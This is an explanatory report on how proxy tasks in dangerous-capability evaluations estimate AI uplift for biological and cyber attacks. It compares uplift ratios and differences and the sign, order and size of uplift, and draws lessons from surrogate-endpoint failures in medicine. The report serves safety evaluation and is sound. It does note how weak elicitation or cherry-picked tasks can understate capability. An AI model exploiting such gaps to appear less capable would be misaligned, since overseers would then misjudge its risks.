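# Proxy tasks in dangerous-capability evaluation: must they predict the direction of AI uplift if they misstate its size?

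## What uplift and proxy tasks are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some evaluations also cover harm an AI system might cause on its own, but this report is about those that test help given to people. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

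Many dangerous-capability evaluations aim to measure uplift, which is the change in what people achieve on a task when they have an AI system, compared with the same or similar people without it. The target task is the one whose outcome matters, such as an attack on a real company's network. Evaluators cannot let volunteers attempt that, so they measure performance on a safer or cheaper proxy task instead. An evaluator may correctly conclude from a proxy that a model helps but be far off about how much, and it is not obvious when such a result is good enough.

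### From threat scenario to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators identify the ways an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks to estimate whether it could, and try to get the model to perform them. Success triggers an action, such as holding back the release. Adding the target task explicitly gives four parts: a threat scenario (a person with little technical skill wants to break into company networks), a target task (a complete attack on a defended network), a proxy (the same sequence of steps on a simulated network), and a decision (whether to restrict the model's help with hacking).

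A threat scenario usually allows many routes to the same harm, and a study can cover only a few of them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies, and one warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on routes that nobody studied. Barnett and Thiergart raise the same worry about proxies. They argue that failure at a proxy shows a model is safe only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the target. If there is an unforeseen way around the proxy, a model could fail the proxy and still succeed at the target. This condition does not imply that a model that passes the proxy is dangerous. It also concerns what a model can do, not how much people gain by having it.

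Researchers use proxies mainly because the target task is a crime or a catastrophe. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) accept proxies for this reason but warn that performance on them does not always predict performance on the real task, and they propose a protocol for checking the link. Another reason is that trials with people can take months, and researchers cannot simply rerun them when a new model appears. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI described a growing set of automated tests, meant to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside slower "deep dives" led by experts. The participants in human trials are also proxies, because researchers cannot recruit actual attackers and instead use students, professionals or domain experts.

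The final decision is a matter of judgement. Under the same OpenAI policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient and may recommend anything from approving deployment to further evaluation. The company's leadership then decides.

### Which comparison yields uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study include at least three conditions: people working without AI but with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Uplift is the comparison between people with the model and people without it, and does not include the model's solo score.

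Suppose that people with only the internet succeed 30% of the time, the model alone 55%, and people with the model 45%. The model has provided uplift by raising human success by 15 percentage points. But people with the model still do worse than the model alone, presumably because they overrule good advice or garble it. Vaccaro and colleagues use the word synergy only when the combination beats both the human and the AI. Testing the model alone is still useful because when people with the model score exactly what the model scores, they may only be passing on its answers.

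A solo score also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. They conclude that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

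The control condition is the set of tools the comparison group may use, most often the internet without AI. This has become harder to arrange now that search engines have AI built in and websites carry text written by it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, cites Anthropic's wording, "2023 level online resources", which is an attempt to keep AI out of the control group. Participants may also cheat, particularly if the study pays for good results. When AI does help, every control participant who secretly uses it makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. Uplift is also always relative to the tools that AI replaces. For example, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees observed that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants.

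*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word presupposes improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or reduce it. It prefers the neutral "treatment effect". Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer for the same reason but keep using it. The objection is fair, but the term is established and does no harm as long as uplift can be negative, as it can in this report.

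### Difference and ratio

There are two common ways to measure uplift. Both compare H, the performance of people without AI, with HAI, the performance of people with it. The uplift difference is HAI − H, in percentage points when the outcome is a success rate, and 0 means no change. The uplift ratio is HAI / H, and 1 means no change. Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the primary measure because it is easy to interpret and, having no units, can be compared across tasks.

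That last claim needs care, because the ratio and the difference between success rates can rank the same two uplifts in opposite orders. If AI raises success on one task from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4 and the difference is 3 percentage points. If it raises success on an easier task from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5 but the difference is 20 points. Among a thousand people attempting each task, AI would add 30 successes on the harder task and 200 on the easier one. Both measures are correct. Which one matters depends on whether the decision is based on the number of extra successes or on the proportional change in the success rate.

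Whenever H is above zero, the ratio and the difference agree about direction, because a ratio above 1 always goes with a difference above 0. They also agree about which of two models helps more on the same task against the same control group, because both rise with HAI. They can disagree when someone compares different tasks, or studies with different control groups. When graders award the scores, the ratio also depends on where the scale starts. A plan that improves from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 has a ratio of 2. If the scale is relabelled 0 to 4, the same improvement is from 1 to 3 and has a ratio of 3.

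When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable. That interpretation makes sense for true abilities but is risky for results from a small trial. If people without AI have a 10% chance of success, a control group of five will have no successes 59% of the time, and a single success in the AI group would then count as "infinite" uplift. The difference in success rates is still defined, and is 20 percentage points if the AI group also has five people. If neither group has a success, the ratio is 0/0 and cannot be treated as infinite.

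Real studies mix differences and ratios. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. The paper reports speed as a ratio. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. The speed estimates were not statistically significant, and the completion estimates generally weren't either. The speed ratios also cover only people who finished, and the novices who finish with AI may differ from those who finish without it.

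### Sign, order and size

An evaluator can use a proxy task to judge the sign of uplift (whether the model helps at all), the order (which of several models helps more) and the size (how much a model helps). In the invented figures below, 20% of people without AI succeed on the proxy and 5% succeed on the target.

| Model | Success with AI, proxy | Uplift, proxy | Success with AI, target | Uplift, target |
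|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +30 points (ratio 2.5) | 9% | +4 points (ratio 1.8) |
| B | 35% | +15 points (ratio 1.75) | 11% | +6 points (ratio 2.2) |
| C | 25% | +5 points (ratio 1.25) | 3% | −2 points (ratio 0.6) |

Sign agreement means that a model helps people on both the proxy and the target, or hinders them on both. Models A and B meet that test. Model C helps on the proxy but hinders on the target, so an evaluator relying on the proxy would make a sign error, an estimate that points the opposite way from the true effect. This error would lead to needless restrictions. It would be more worrying if a model hindered people on the proxy but helped them on the target.

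Order preservation means that if one model gives more uplift than another on the proxy, it also gives more on the target. This fails for A and B, which swap places, although C comes last on both tasks. The proxy misstates the size of the uplift for all three models.

If A, B and C instead added 12, 6 and 2 points in the target column, the proxy would get the sign and order right but still overstate every difference by a factor of 2.5. Whether a proxy gets the size right can also depend on the unit. If a model doubles success on both tasks, from 20% to 40% on one and from 5% to 10% on the other, the ratios are the same but the differences are 20 points and 5 points.

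### The main kinds of proxy

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (December 2024), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies biosafety evaluations by method and domain. It lists three main methods. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Red-team exercises are adversarial sessions in which testers, usually human, try to draw harmful capabilities out of the model. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have other resources, and they are the only one of the three methods that measures uplift directly. The domains are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge (which the Forum divides into steps from ideation to release and amplification) and automated processes (whether a system can carry out steps by itself).

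Two concepts from research methodology help in judging any of these. Construct validity is the extent to which a study's tasks and measures capture the ability they are supposed to represent. External validity is the extent to which an effect found in the study holds for other people, tasks and settings.

Question sets are the easiest proxy to run but the least direct measure of uplift, because they leave out the user. A model may answer every question correctly and still not improve anyone's results if people ask it the wrong questions or cannot act on its answers. Scores can also rise when test questions have leaked into the training data.

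In a written-plan study, people draft a plan for the harmful task, with or without AI, and graders score it. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies gives ratios for plan-writing from 0.94 (slightly below no change, and not statistically significant) to 2.5. These studies include the user but don't test whether the user can carry out the plan. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap between describing a biological threat and producing one is large, especially for people without training, because they are usually stopped by a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge.

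In a simulated environment, people carry out the task themselves, and the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants attempt attacks on simulated systems between September 2025 and January 2026. A simulation leaves out anything its builders did not think to include, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, doubted that the environments were realistic enough for the uplift to be meaningful. A task that everyone fails also cannot reveal a difference in completion, and almost nobody in the RAND trial completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, so the trial measured the models together with their guardrails.

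Harmless laboratory work is the proxy closest to the physical skill that a biological target task would require. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day procedure. Five had the internet, and five had the internet plus ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. One of the five with only the internet completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with three of the five with AI. The AI group's success rate was three times as high, or 40 percentage points higher, but the difference was only two people. If four of the ten would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. The researchers say that the pilot was too small for statistical significance.

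Even this trial gave participants materials, equipment and an expert's help when they got stuck, all of which an attacker would have to find. Romero-Severson and colleagues also judged their task too easy. If most of the control group can finish, the trial can detect little benefit from AI, so they recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without it. But such tasks make the uplift ratio harder to use, because it can't be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds. A larger trial would help with the problem of small numbers. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one that the Forum funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. It also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet.

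## Deciding what the proxy must get right

What a proxy must get right depends on the decision it informs. A developer may want to know whether a model helps people with a harmful task at all, because a model that gives no help needs no safeguards against that misuse. The proxy then has to get the sign of uplift right. A developer that has already released one model and wants to release its successor on the same terms needs to know whether the successor helps more, so the proxy has to rank the two models correctly by uplift. If the developer's policy requires stricter security once uplift passes a fixed level, the proxy has to get the size right, at least near that level.

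Some evaluation guidance already starts with the decision. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the harmful outcome and the threshold first among the things to measure. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. They start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, divide it into scenarios that each name an attacker, a type of attack and a target, and only then choose proxy tasks. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may prefer tasks that the model does badly. Fixing the decision before choosing tasks leaves less room for this.

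### The case for requiring sign and order only

One possible criterion is that a proxy must get the sign of uplift and the ranking of models by uplift right, but may misstate the size. The main argument for it is that many decisions don't depend on size. A developer that adds safeguards whenever a new model helps attackers more than the old one did will make the same decision whether the proxy shows an increase of 5 points or 50.

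Size is also the property least likely to carry over from one task to another. People without AI usually succeed more often on a proxy than they would on the target. When that happens and AI has any effect, the proxy can't match the target on both the uplift ratio and the uplift difference, so an evaluator has to choose one of these measures before judging whether the proxy gets the size right. The sign and the order usually don't depend on that choice.

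To show that a proxy gets the size of uplift right, evaluators have to measure uplift on the target itself, which the proxy was meant to avoid. If they rejected every proxy that lacked such evidence, they would have little left except expert opinion and very expensive trials. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that of a well-powered uplift study at millions.

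The published criterion most similar to this one comes from online product testing. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) describe how Google tests changes to a large recommendation system. The outcome that matters, the long-term number of daily users, is noisy and slow to measure, so they build a proxy from quicker measures. They want the proxy to have sensitivity (it detects effects) and directionality (it agrees with the long-term effect). They write that they design the proxy only to anticipate whether there is a long-term effect, not to estimate it.

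They built the proxy from about 300 experiments and tried it on more than 500 later ones. Where the long-term effect was statistically significant, the proxy was also significant 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term number of users. The proxy was never significant in the wrong direction in that set, although they had seen this happen in other analyses, in fewer than 1% of experiments. These results are encouraging, but Google could check its proxy against hundreds of real outcomes from similar experiments, and nobody has that many for biological attacks.

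Judging a proxy by whether it ranks models correctly also has a precedent. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) scores easy-to-run measures by how well they reproduce the ranking of models on harder tasks. The best combination of three reached a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper concerns the general abilities of language models, not uplift.

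### Sign and order as one rule

Sign and order look like separate requirements, but they are the same requirement applied to different comparisons. Let A and B be the success rates of people with models A and B, and H again the rate without AI, all on the same task. The uplifts are A − H and B − H. Subtracting one from the other gives

(B − H) − (A − H) = B − A.

The control group's score cancels when we compare the uplift from two models. Let A and B be the scores of participants using model A and model B, and let H be the score of a control group with internet access. Then (B − H) − (A − H) = B − A, so model B gives more uplift exactly when B − A is positive. This difference is also the uplift from model B when the control group has model A instead of the internet. Ratios behave the same way, because (B / H) / (A / H) = B / A. The proxy must therefore agree with the target about which score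 is higher in every comparison that the decision uses. An evaluator can also treat "no AI" as another entry in the ranking of models and check whether the proxy puts the whole list in the right order.

This works only if both models share a control condition. Suppose the success rate in one trial is 20% without AI and 35% with model A. In a later trial, with more capable participants, it is 35% without AI and 45% with model B. Model A has the larger uplift, at 15 points against 10, but people with model B succeed more often. B − A doesn't give the difference in uplift here, because it includes the difference between the two control groups.

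Getting one comparison right does not guarantee the other. In the invented cases below, all figures are uplift differences in percentage points.

| Case | Proxy uplift of three models | Target uplift of the same models | Order | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target = 0.3 × proxy − 5 | 10, 30, 50 | −2, 4, 10 | Correct | Wrong for one model |
| Same signs, reversed order | 10, 30, 50 | 6, 4, 2 | Wrong | Correct for all |

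With the formula in the top row, more uplift on the proxy always means more uplift on the target, so the proxy ranks the models correctly. But any model with a proxy uplift below about 16.7 points makes people worse at the target. In the bottom row, every model helps on both tasks, but an evaluator who relied on the proxy would treat the model that helps least on the target as the most dangerous.

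Both properties hold if target uplift always rises with proxy uplift and is zero when proxy uplift is zero. The criterion requires nothing else of the relationship, so target uplift could be a tenth of proxy uplift for weak models and half of it for strong ones.

Li (2026), in *UpliftBench*, proves a matching result in uplift modelling, a field unrelated to AI safety. Uplift modelling, used in marketing and social policy, means predicting which individuals will benefit from a treatment, such as which customers will buy something because of a promotion. Li shows that any measure based only on the ranking of individuals gives the same score to two sets of predictions that differ by a constant. But adding a constant can turn predicted harm into predicted benefit, so a ranking measure cannot identify the best set of predictions if the rule is to treat everyone whose predicted uplift is zero or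 more.

Li also tested how much this matters, using data from a job-training experiment. Under the zero cut-off, picking a prediction method by common ranking measures did no better than picking one at random. The resulting risk (one minus the estimated average outcome) was 14–15% higher than when Li picked the method by that risk directly. For one standard ranking measure, moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted to the data removed 81% of the loss. All ten data sets were different splits of the same sample, so Li calls the loss modest and relies more on the proof.

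The problem disappeared when the rule was to treat a fixed share of people, because then only rank matters. Similarly, an AI evaluation team that has five models and money for one laboratory trial can use a proxy that only ranks them, since it will test the top model regardless. A team that has to decide whether any of the five needs safeguards must also know which proxy score corresponds to zero uplift. Li used real outcomes to find the better cut-off. Doing the same for a dangerous task would take at least one anchor study, which measures a model on the target task or the closest safe version of it.

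### What researchers ask of a proxy

Vaccaro and colleagues ask that uplift on proxies correlate with uplift on their targets. They propose measuring the uplift ratio on both tasks in many proxy-target pairs and calculating the correlation across pairs. Because evaluators can't run the dangerous targets, they would first do this with safe tasks, then use a similarity score to judge whether the result extends to a dangerous pair. Experts would rate each task on 18 features, such as complexity, required knowledge of biology, and how easily others could detect it. In their worked example, a formula gives a pair with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid. They chose the formula's numbers to illustrate the method rather than estimating them from data, and the same numbers would give a pair with no similarity a 68% chance.

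Even a perfect correlation between proxy and target uplift doesn't guarantee that they agree on direction. If three proxies give ratios of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 and their targets give 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the correlation is exactly 1, but AI makes people worse at the first target. Because the correlation is calculated across tasks, it would show that targets with high uplift tend to have proxies with high uplift, but not that two models rank in the same order on a particular proxy and its target.

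SecureBio suggests that, after an uplift study, researchers should check whether the gap in uplift between two models matches the gap in their scores on a relevant benchmark. If the gaps match for many models, the benchmark could replace the study when a new model appears. SecureBio calls such benchmarks "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Matching gaps would establish the order of the models and the size of the steps between them, but not whether a given model's uplift is positive or negative, because gaps stay the same when every value shifts by the same amount.

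| Relationship between proxy uplift and target uplift | Order secured? | Sign secured? |
|---|---|---|
| Target is a fixed positive multiple of proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps between models are equal | Yes | No |
| Perfect positive correlation across models | Yes | No |
| High but imperfect correlation across models | No | No |
| Same signs only | No | Yes |

Realism differs from sign agreement and correlation because evaluators can judge it before they have any results from the target. It is therefore best treated as evidence that a proxy will predict the direction of uplift correctly. An unrealistic task may still predict which of two models helps attackers more, and a realistic one may leave out the single step at which AI stops helping. The cybersecurity researcher who asked Paskov and colleagues "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" therefore goes too far,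 if taken literally. Another interviewee suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers about a proxy's quality before the study starts, and recording in advance what each result would imply about the real world. That would at least stop people from waiting until they see an unwelcome result to object that the task was unrealistic.

### Thresholds that need more than direction

The criterion may be too weak, because a danger threshold is usually a fixed level. Suppose a policy requires stricter security when a model raises novices' success on the target by 10 points or more. On the proxy, model A adds 15 points and model B adds 25. On the target, they could add 1 and 2 points, so that neither crosses the threshold, or 12 and 20, so that both do. The proxy gets the sign and order right in both cases. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that matters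 for safety, and knowing that the uplift is positive establishes only that the ratio is above 1.

Order can also mislead over a series of releases. If each model helps attackers slightly more than the last, and a developer compares each one only with its predecessor, every increase looks small while the total grows. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing every new model with the same early model, or with no AI, shows the accumulated change, but someone still has to decide how much change is too much.

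METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, wants a measure of dangerous capability that is continuous and "evenly-spaced", not just correct at one threshold. Developers could then forecast dangerous capability and state how far a model is from needing protective measures. Even spacing is a requirement about size, because a ten-point step should mean the same increase in danger anywhere on the scale. A proxy that only ranks models correctly doesn't meet this requirement.

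A threshold can also be qualitative. For Goemans and colleagues, a model gives a technical non-expert dangerous uplift if it raises that person's performance to the level of a more capable attacker, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. They chose a qualitative threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate quantitative ones reliably. Applying their definition means checking whether non-experts with the model do at least as well as apprentices without it. This is again the direction of a difference, so the rule about comparisons covers it.

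But for this comparison, the proxy must correctly rank not only models but also people of different skill levels. A short, self-contained hacking puzzle might favour novices with AI, while a large, badly documented real network might favour apprentices with experience. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing how each kind of attacker performs with internet search alone, but they concede that volunteers may not share the motives and practical constraints of real attackers.

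When the threshold is a number, the developer has to work out which proxy score corresponds to it. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a developer who can't do this could set a low score that triggers a fresh look at the risks, or commit to a conservative upper limit. Both options replace an accurate estimate of the uplift's size with a deliberate error in a known direction.

### Proxies that work in one direction

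The criterion can also be too strong, because a proxy with the wrong sign for many models can still support a decision. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes inability arguments, in which a team designs proxy tasks so that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the target, the condition Barnett and Thiergart set. The developer then tries to train the system to do these tasks. If the system still fails, and the training was good enough to bring out whatever ability it has, the developer can argue that the system is too weak to be dangerous. Goemans and colleagues likewise count a proxy as adequate if failure on it implies that the scenario is of no concern.

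Such a proxy can rule out a danger but cannot confirm one. *dangerous capability tests should be harder* makes this complaint about current tests in general. According to the essay, even a laboratory study in which AI helped would not confirm a danger, since some experts would still raise credible objections.

Suppose the proxy is a necessary step in the target task, so everyone who could complete the target could also complete the proxy. If only 4% of people with the model complete the proxy, then at most 4% would complete the target, and the uplift on the target is at most 4 percentage points. The proxy therefore limits the size of the uplift, even though it might badly overstate it. It doesn't limit the ratio, because a rise from 0.1% to 4% is fortyfold, and for a catastrophic harm even 4 points may be far too many.

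The limit comes from how often people with the model complete the proxy, not from the uplift on it. If 95% of people complete the proxy with or without AI, the proxy shows no uplift, but AI might still help with a later step and raise success on the target from 5% to 30%. Inferring no uplift on the target from no uplift on a necessary step is therefore a logical error, however good the trial was.

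A proxy can rule in a danger only if it is at least as hard as the target, so that anyone who completes the proxy could also complete the target. If 30% of people using the model complete such a proxy, and no more than 5% could complete the target without AI, then the model's uplift on the target is at least 25 percentage points. Such proxies are rare because making a task safe usually makes it easier. The expert help at Los Alamos, for example, made the task easier. Barnett and Thiergart draw a more modest conclusion from success on a proxy, which is that security measures must at minimum guard against the capabilities a model has demonstrated.

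Evaluators must also cover more ground to show safety than to show danger, because uplift on one realistic route to the harm is enough to establish a danger, but finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on the others. The interviewee who raised this with Paskov and colleagues accepted that researchers have to restrict the routes "in order to be able to study anything at all". Paskov and colleagues think the restriction is defensible if researchers state it clearly and match it to their question. As a partial answer, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the least demanding scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that models and people find the same things difficult.

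A conclusion that a model is safe can also become false over time. The same interviewee complained that studies confuse how well people use a model now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A trial that measures the first may reveal little about the second, but a decision to release a model usually depends on both. *Safety Cases* therefore requires an argument that the system will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it.

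Better models weaken this kind of argument further. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR says that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify claims that their models are safe. Once a model scores high on a proxy that can only rule danger out, the proxy gives no further information about whether the model is dangerous. Evaluators then need a harder proxy, or one that meets the stronger requirement of getting the sign right in both directions.

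### Why a test of sign needs cases without uplift

Checking a proxy's sign by counting how often it agrees with the target can be badly misleading when AI nearly always helps. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies contains nine uplift ratios, and eight of them are above 1. If real tasks gave the same mix, a proxy that always indicated "help" would be right in eight cases out of nine without measuring anything.

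Suppose AI helps on the target task in eight of ten comparisons. A proxy that always shows help agrees with the target in 80% of cases. A second proxy, which shows help in seven of those eight cases and no help in the other two, agrees in 90%. The totals are close, but only the second can show when a model doesn't help. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for targets where AI helps, makes no difference or hinders.

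*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) does something similar for online experiments, sorting 554 of them into a table by whether the proxy and the long-term outcome were each negative, neutral or positive. Experiments in which both moved significantly in the same direction count in the proxy's favour. Zito and colleagues add that the neutral outcomes need a separate check. They found that in experiments with no significant long-term effect, following the proxy would still have improved the outcome on average.

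"Neutral" in these tables means that the experiment didn't detect an effect, and a small trial may fail to detect a large one. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers who want to claim that a model makes no difference to first run an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within limits fixed in advance. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* also warns that when the proxy and the outcome come from the same experiment, they share some of the same random noise, which can make them seem to agree. An uplift study would have this problem if the same volunteers did both tasks, because a chance surplus of skilled people in the AI group would raise its scores on both.

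Evaluators can arrange cases without uplift fairly easily when the tasks are safe. They can give participants an old model that is too weak to help, or choose a target task for which AI has already proved useless. Paskov and colleagues cite a trial in which access to AI did not improve software developers' performance. Testing a reliably useless model also lets evaluators find the proxy score that corresponds to no uplift on the target, which they can't learn from the ranking of the other models.

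### False reassurance and false alarm

Vaccaro and colleagues, like SecureBio, regard a missed danger as a worse sign error than a false alarm. In a missed danger, the proxy shows no help but the target uplift is positive. SecureBio adds that a poorly designed uplift study can miss a danger too. Readers may take the result to mean "no risk" when the study was unable to detect the risk.

Counting correct signs is therefore a poor way to choose between proxies. The figures below are invented. They cover 100 models, 10 of which give real uplift on the target, and count one missed danger as 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

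| Proxy | Dangers missed | False alarms | Correct signs | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 93 | 45 |
| Y | 0 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Always reports help | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

Proxy X is right far more often, but proxy Y is the better choice whenever a missed danger does more harm than 12.5 false alarms. That doesn't justify using a proxy that always indicates that AI helps, since Y avoids the same misses with a third of the false alarms. False alarms matter because restrictions also fall on people who use a model for legitimate work. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave the benefits of legitimate use out of their safety case, assuming that someone has already weighed them when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The ratio of 20 would therefore have to come from that judgement, not from the evaluators.

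Developers can also make it less likely that they miss a dangerous model by setting a low cut-off. One company's *pre frontier safety framework* sets its benchmark thresholds conservatively, on the grounds that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. This margin protects against a proxy that understates uplift by a limited amount, but it helps much less when the proxy ranks models in the wrong order. If a harmless model scores above a dangerous one, any cut-off low enough to catch the dangerous model also catches the harmless one.

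## How a proxy can show uplift when the real task shows none or harm

A low cut-off makes developers less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it can't correct a proxy that gets the direction of uplift wrong. Medical researchers have studied how that happens. They often can't wait to see whether a drug prolongs life, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as heart rhythm. The trial still tests the real drug on real patients, and only the outcome is replaced. A proxy task in an AI evaluation may also replace the people, the setting and the time they have, so it can fail in every way a surrogate can, and in others.

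### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption on survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild or no symptoms.

The investigators first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's arrhythmia, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 1989, and the investigators had found such a drug for 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients, in whom a drug had already improved the surrogate, went on to the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

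After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, so the drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.4. The extra deaths were related to heart rhythm, which the drugs acted on. In the preliminary figures, 33 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo. Nobody could explain how drugs that suppressed minor arrhythmias had led to more fatal ones.

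Extra beats help predict which patients will die suddenly, and the trial did not refute that link, but removing the beats does not necessarily keep patients alive. Similarly, the quality of a written plan might predict which volunteers would succeed at a real task, yet mislead an evaluator about whether AI helps them.

The result did not settle the question for every drug. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators kept testing moricizine against its own placebo and changed the entry rules to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Similarly, a reversal with one AI model does not establish what will happen with the next.

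### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this pattern the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing the signs of the first two effects is therefore not enough to predict the sign of the third. A small trial can also get the sign wrong by chance, but the paradox would remain even in a trial of a million people.

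Chen and colleagues show that the paradox can occur under every earlier definition of a good surrogate they examine, including the "strong surrogate", which carries the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. They therefore propose stricter definitions, under which a surrogate counts as "consistent" only if it avoids the paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that neither of the two main approaches to testing surrogates fully rules out the paradox.

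VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traces the paradox to three causes. The treatment may harm the outcome without acting through the surrogate. The surrogate and the outcome may be correlated only because something else causes both. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. All three have clear equivalents when the treatment is access to an AI system and the surrogate is a score on a proxy task.

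### Effects that bypass the proxy

In an invented example, evaluators ask people to write a plan for a difficult practical task, and AI raises the share of adequate plans from 40% to 80%. On the real task, people with an adequate plan succeed 20% of the time and people with a poor one 10%. But people who rely on AI practise less, which multiplies their chance of success by 0.7 whatever plan they have.

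Without AI, the success rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%. With AI, better plans alone would raise it to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%, but the lost practice reduces that to 0.7 × 18% = 12.6%. The proxy shows an uplift of 40 percentage points, while real success falls by 1.4 points.

Moving 40% of people from a poor plan to an adequate one is worth only 4 points on the real task, because an adequate plan adds just 10 points to anyone's chance of success. A fairly small loss elsewhere can cancel that. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of adequate plans without and with AI, a and b are the success rates with an adequate and a poor plan, and m is the multiplier for lost practice, then AI helps on the real task only when

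m > [b + p₀(a − b)] / [b + p₁(a − b)].

Here the right-hand side is 14/18, or about 0.78. AI makes no difference if lost practice cuts success by about 22%, and does harm if the cut is larger. If an adequate plan instead raised success from 10% to 60%, the success rate would be 30% without AI and 50% with better plans alone. Lost practice would then have to cut success by more than 40% before AI did harm. At a multiplier of 0.7, people with AI would still succeed more often, at 35%. A reversal is therefore most likely when the proxy covers a step that matters little to the final result.

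AI can also help with the real task without affecting proxy results, as when it improves only a later step that the proxy leaves out. Evaluators then see no uplift and miss a danger.

### Skill as a common cause

Plan quality may correlate with success at the real task because skilled people do well at both. Suppose half the participants are skilled, and that 80% of them write an adequate plan and 30% succeed at the real task. Among the unskilled, 20% write an adequate plan and 2% succeed. Suppose also that the plan itself has no effect on anyone's success.

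Without AI, 24.4% of these people with adequate plans succeed, compared with 7.6% of those with poor plans, so the plan looks like an excellent proxy. But if AI lets everyone write an adequate plan, proxy performance rises from 50% to 100% while real success stays at 16%, because AI has improved the plans but not the skill.

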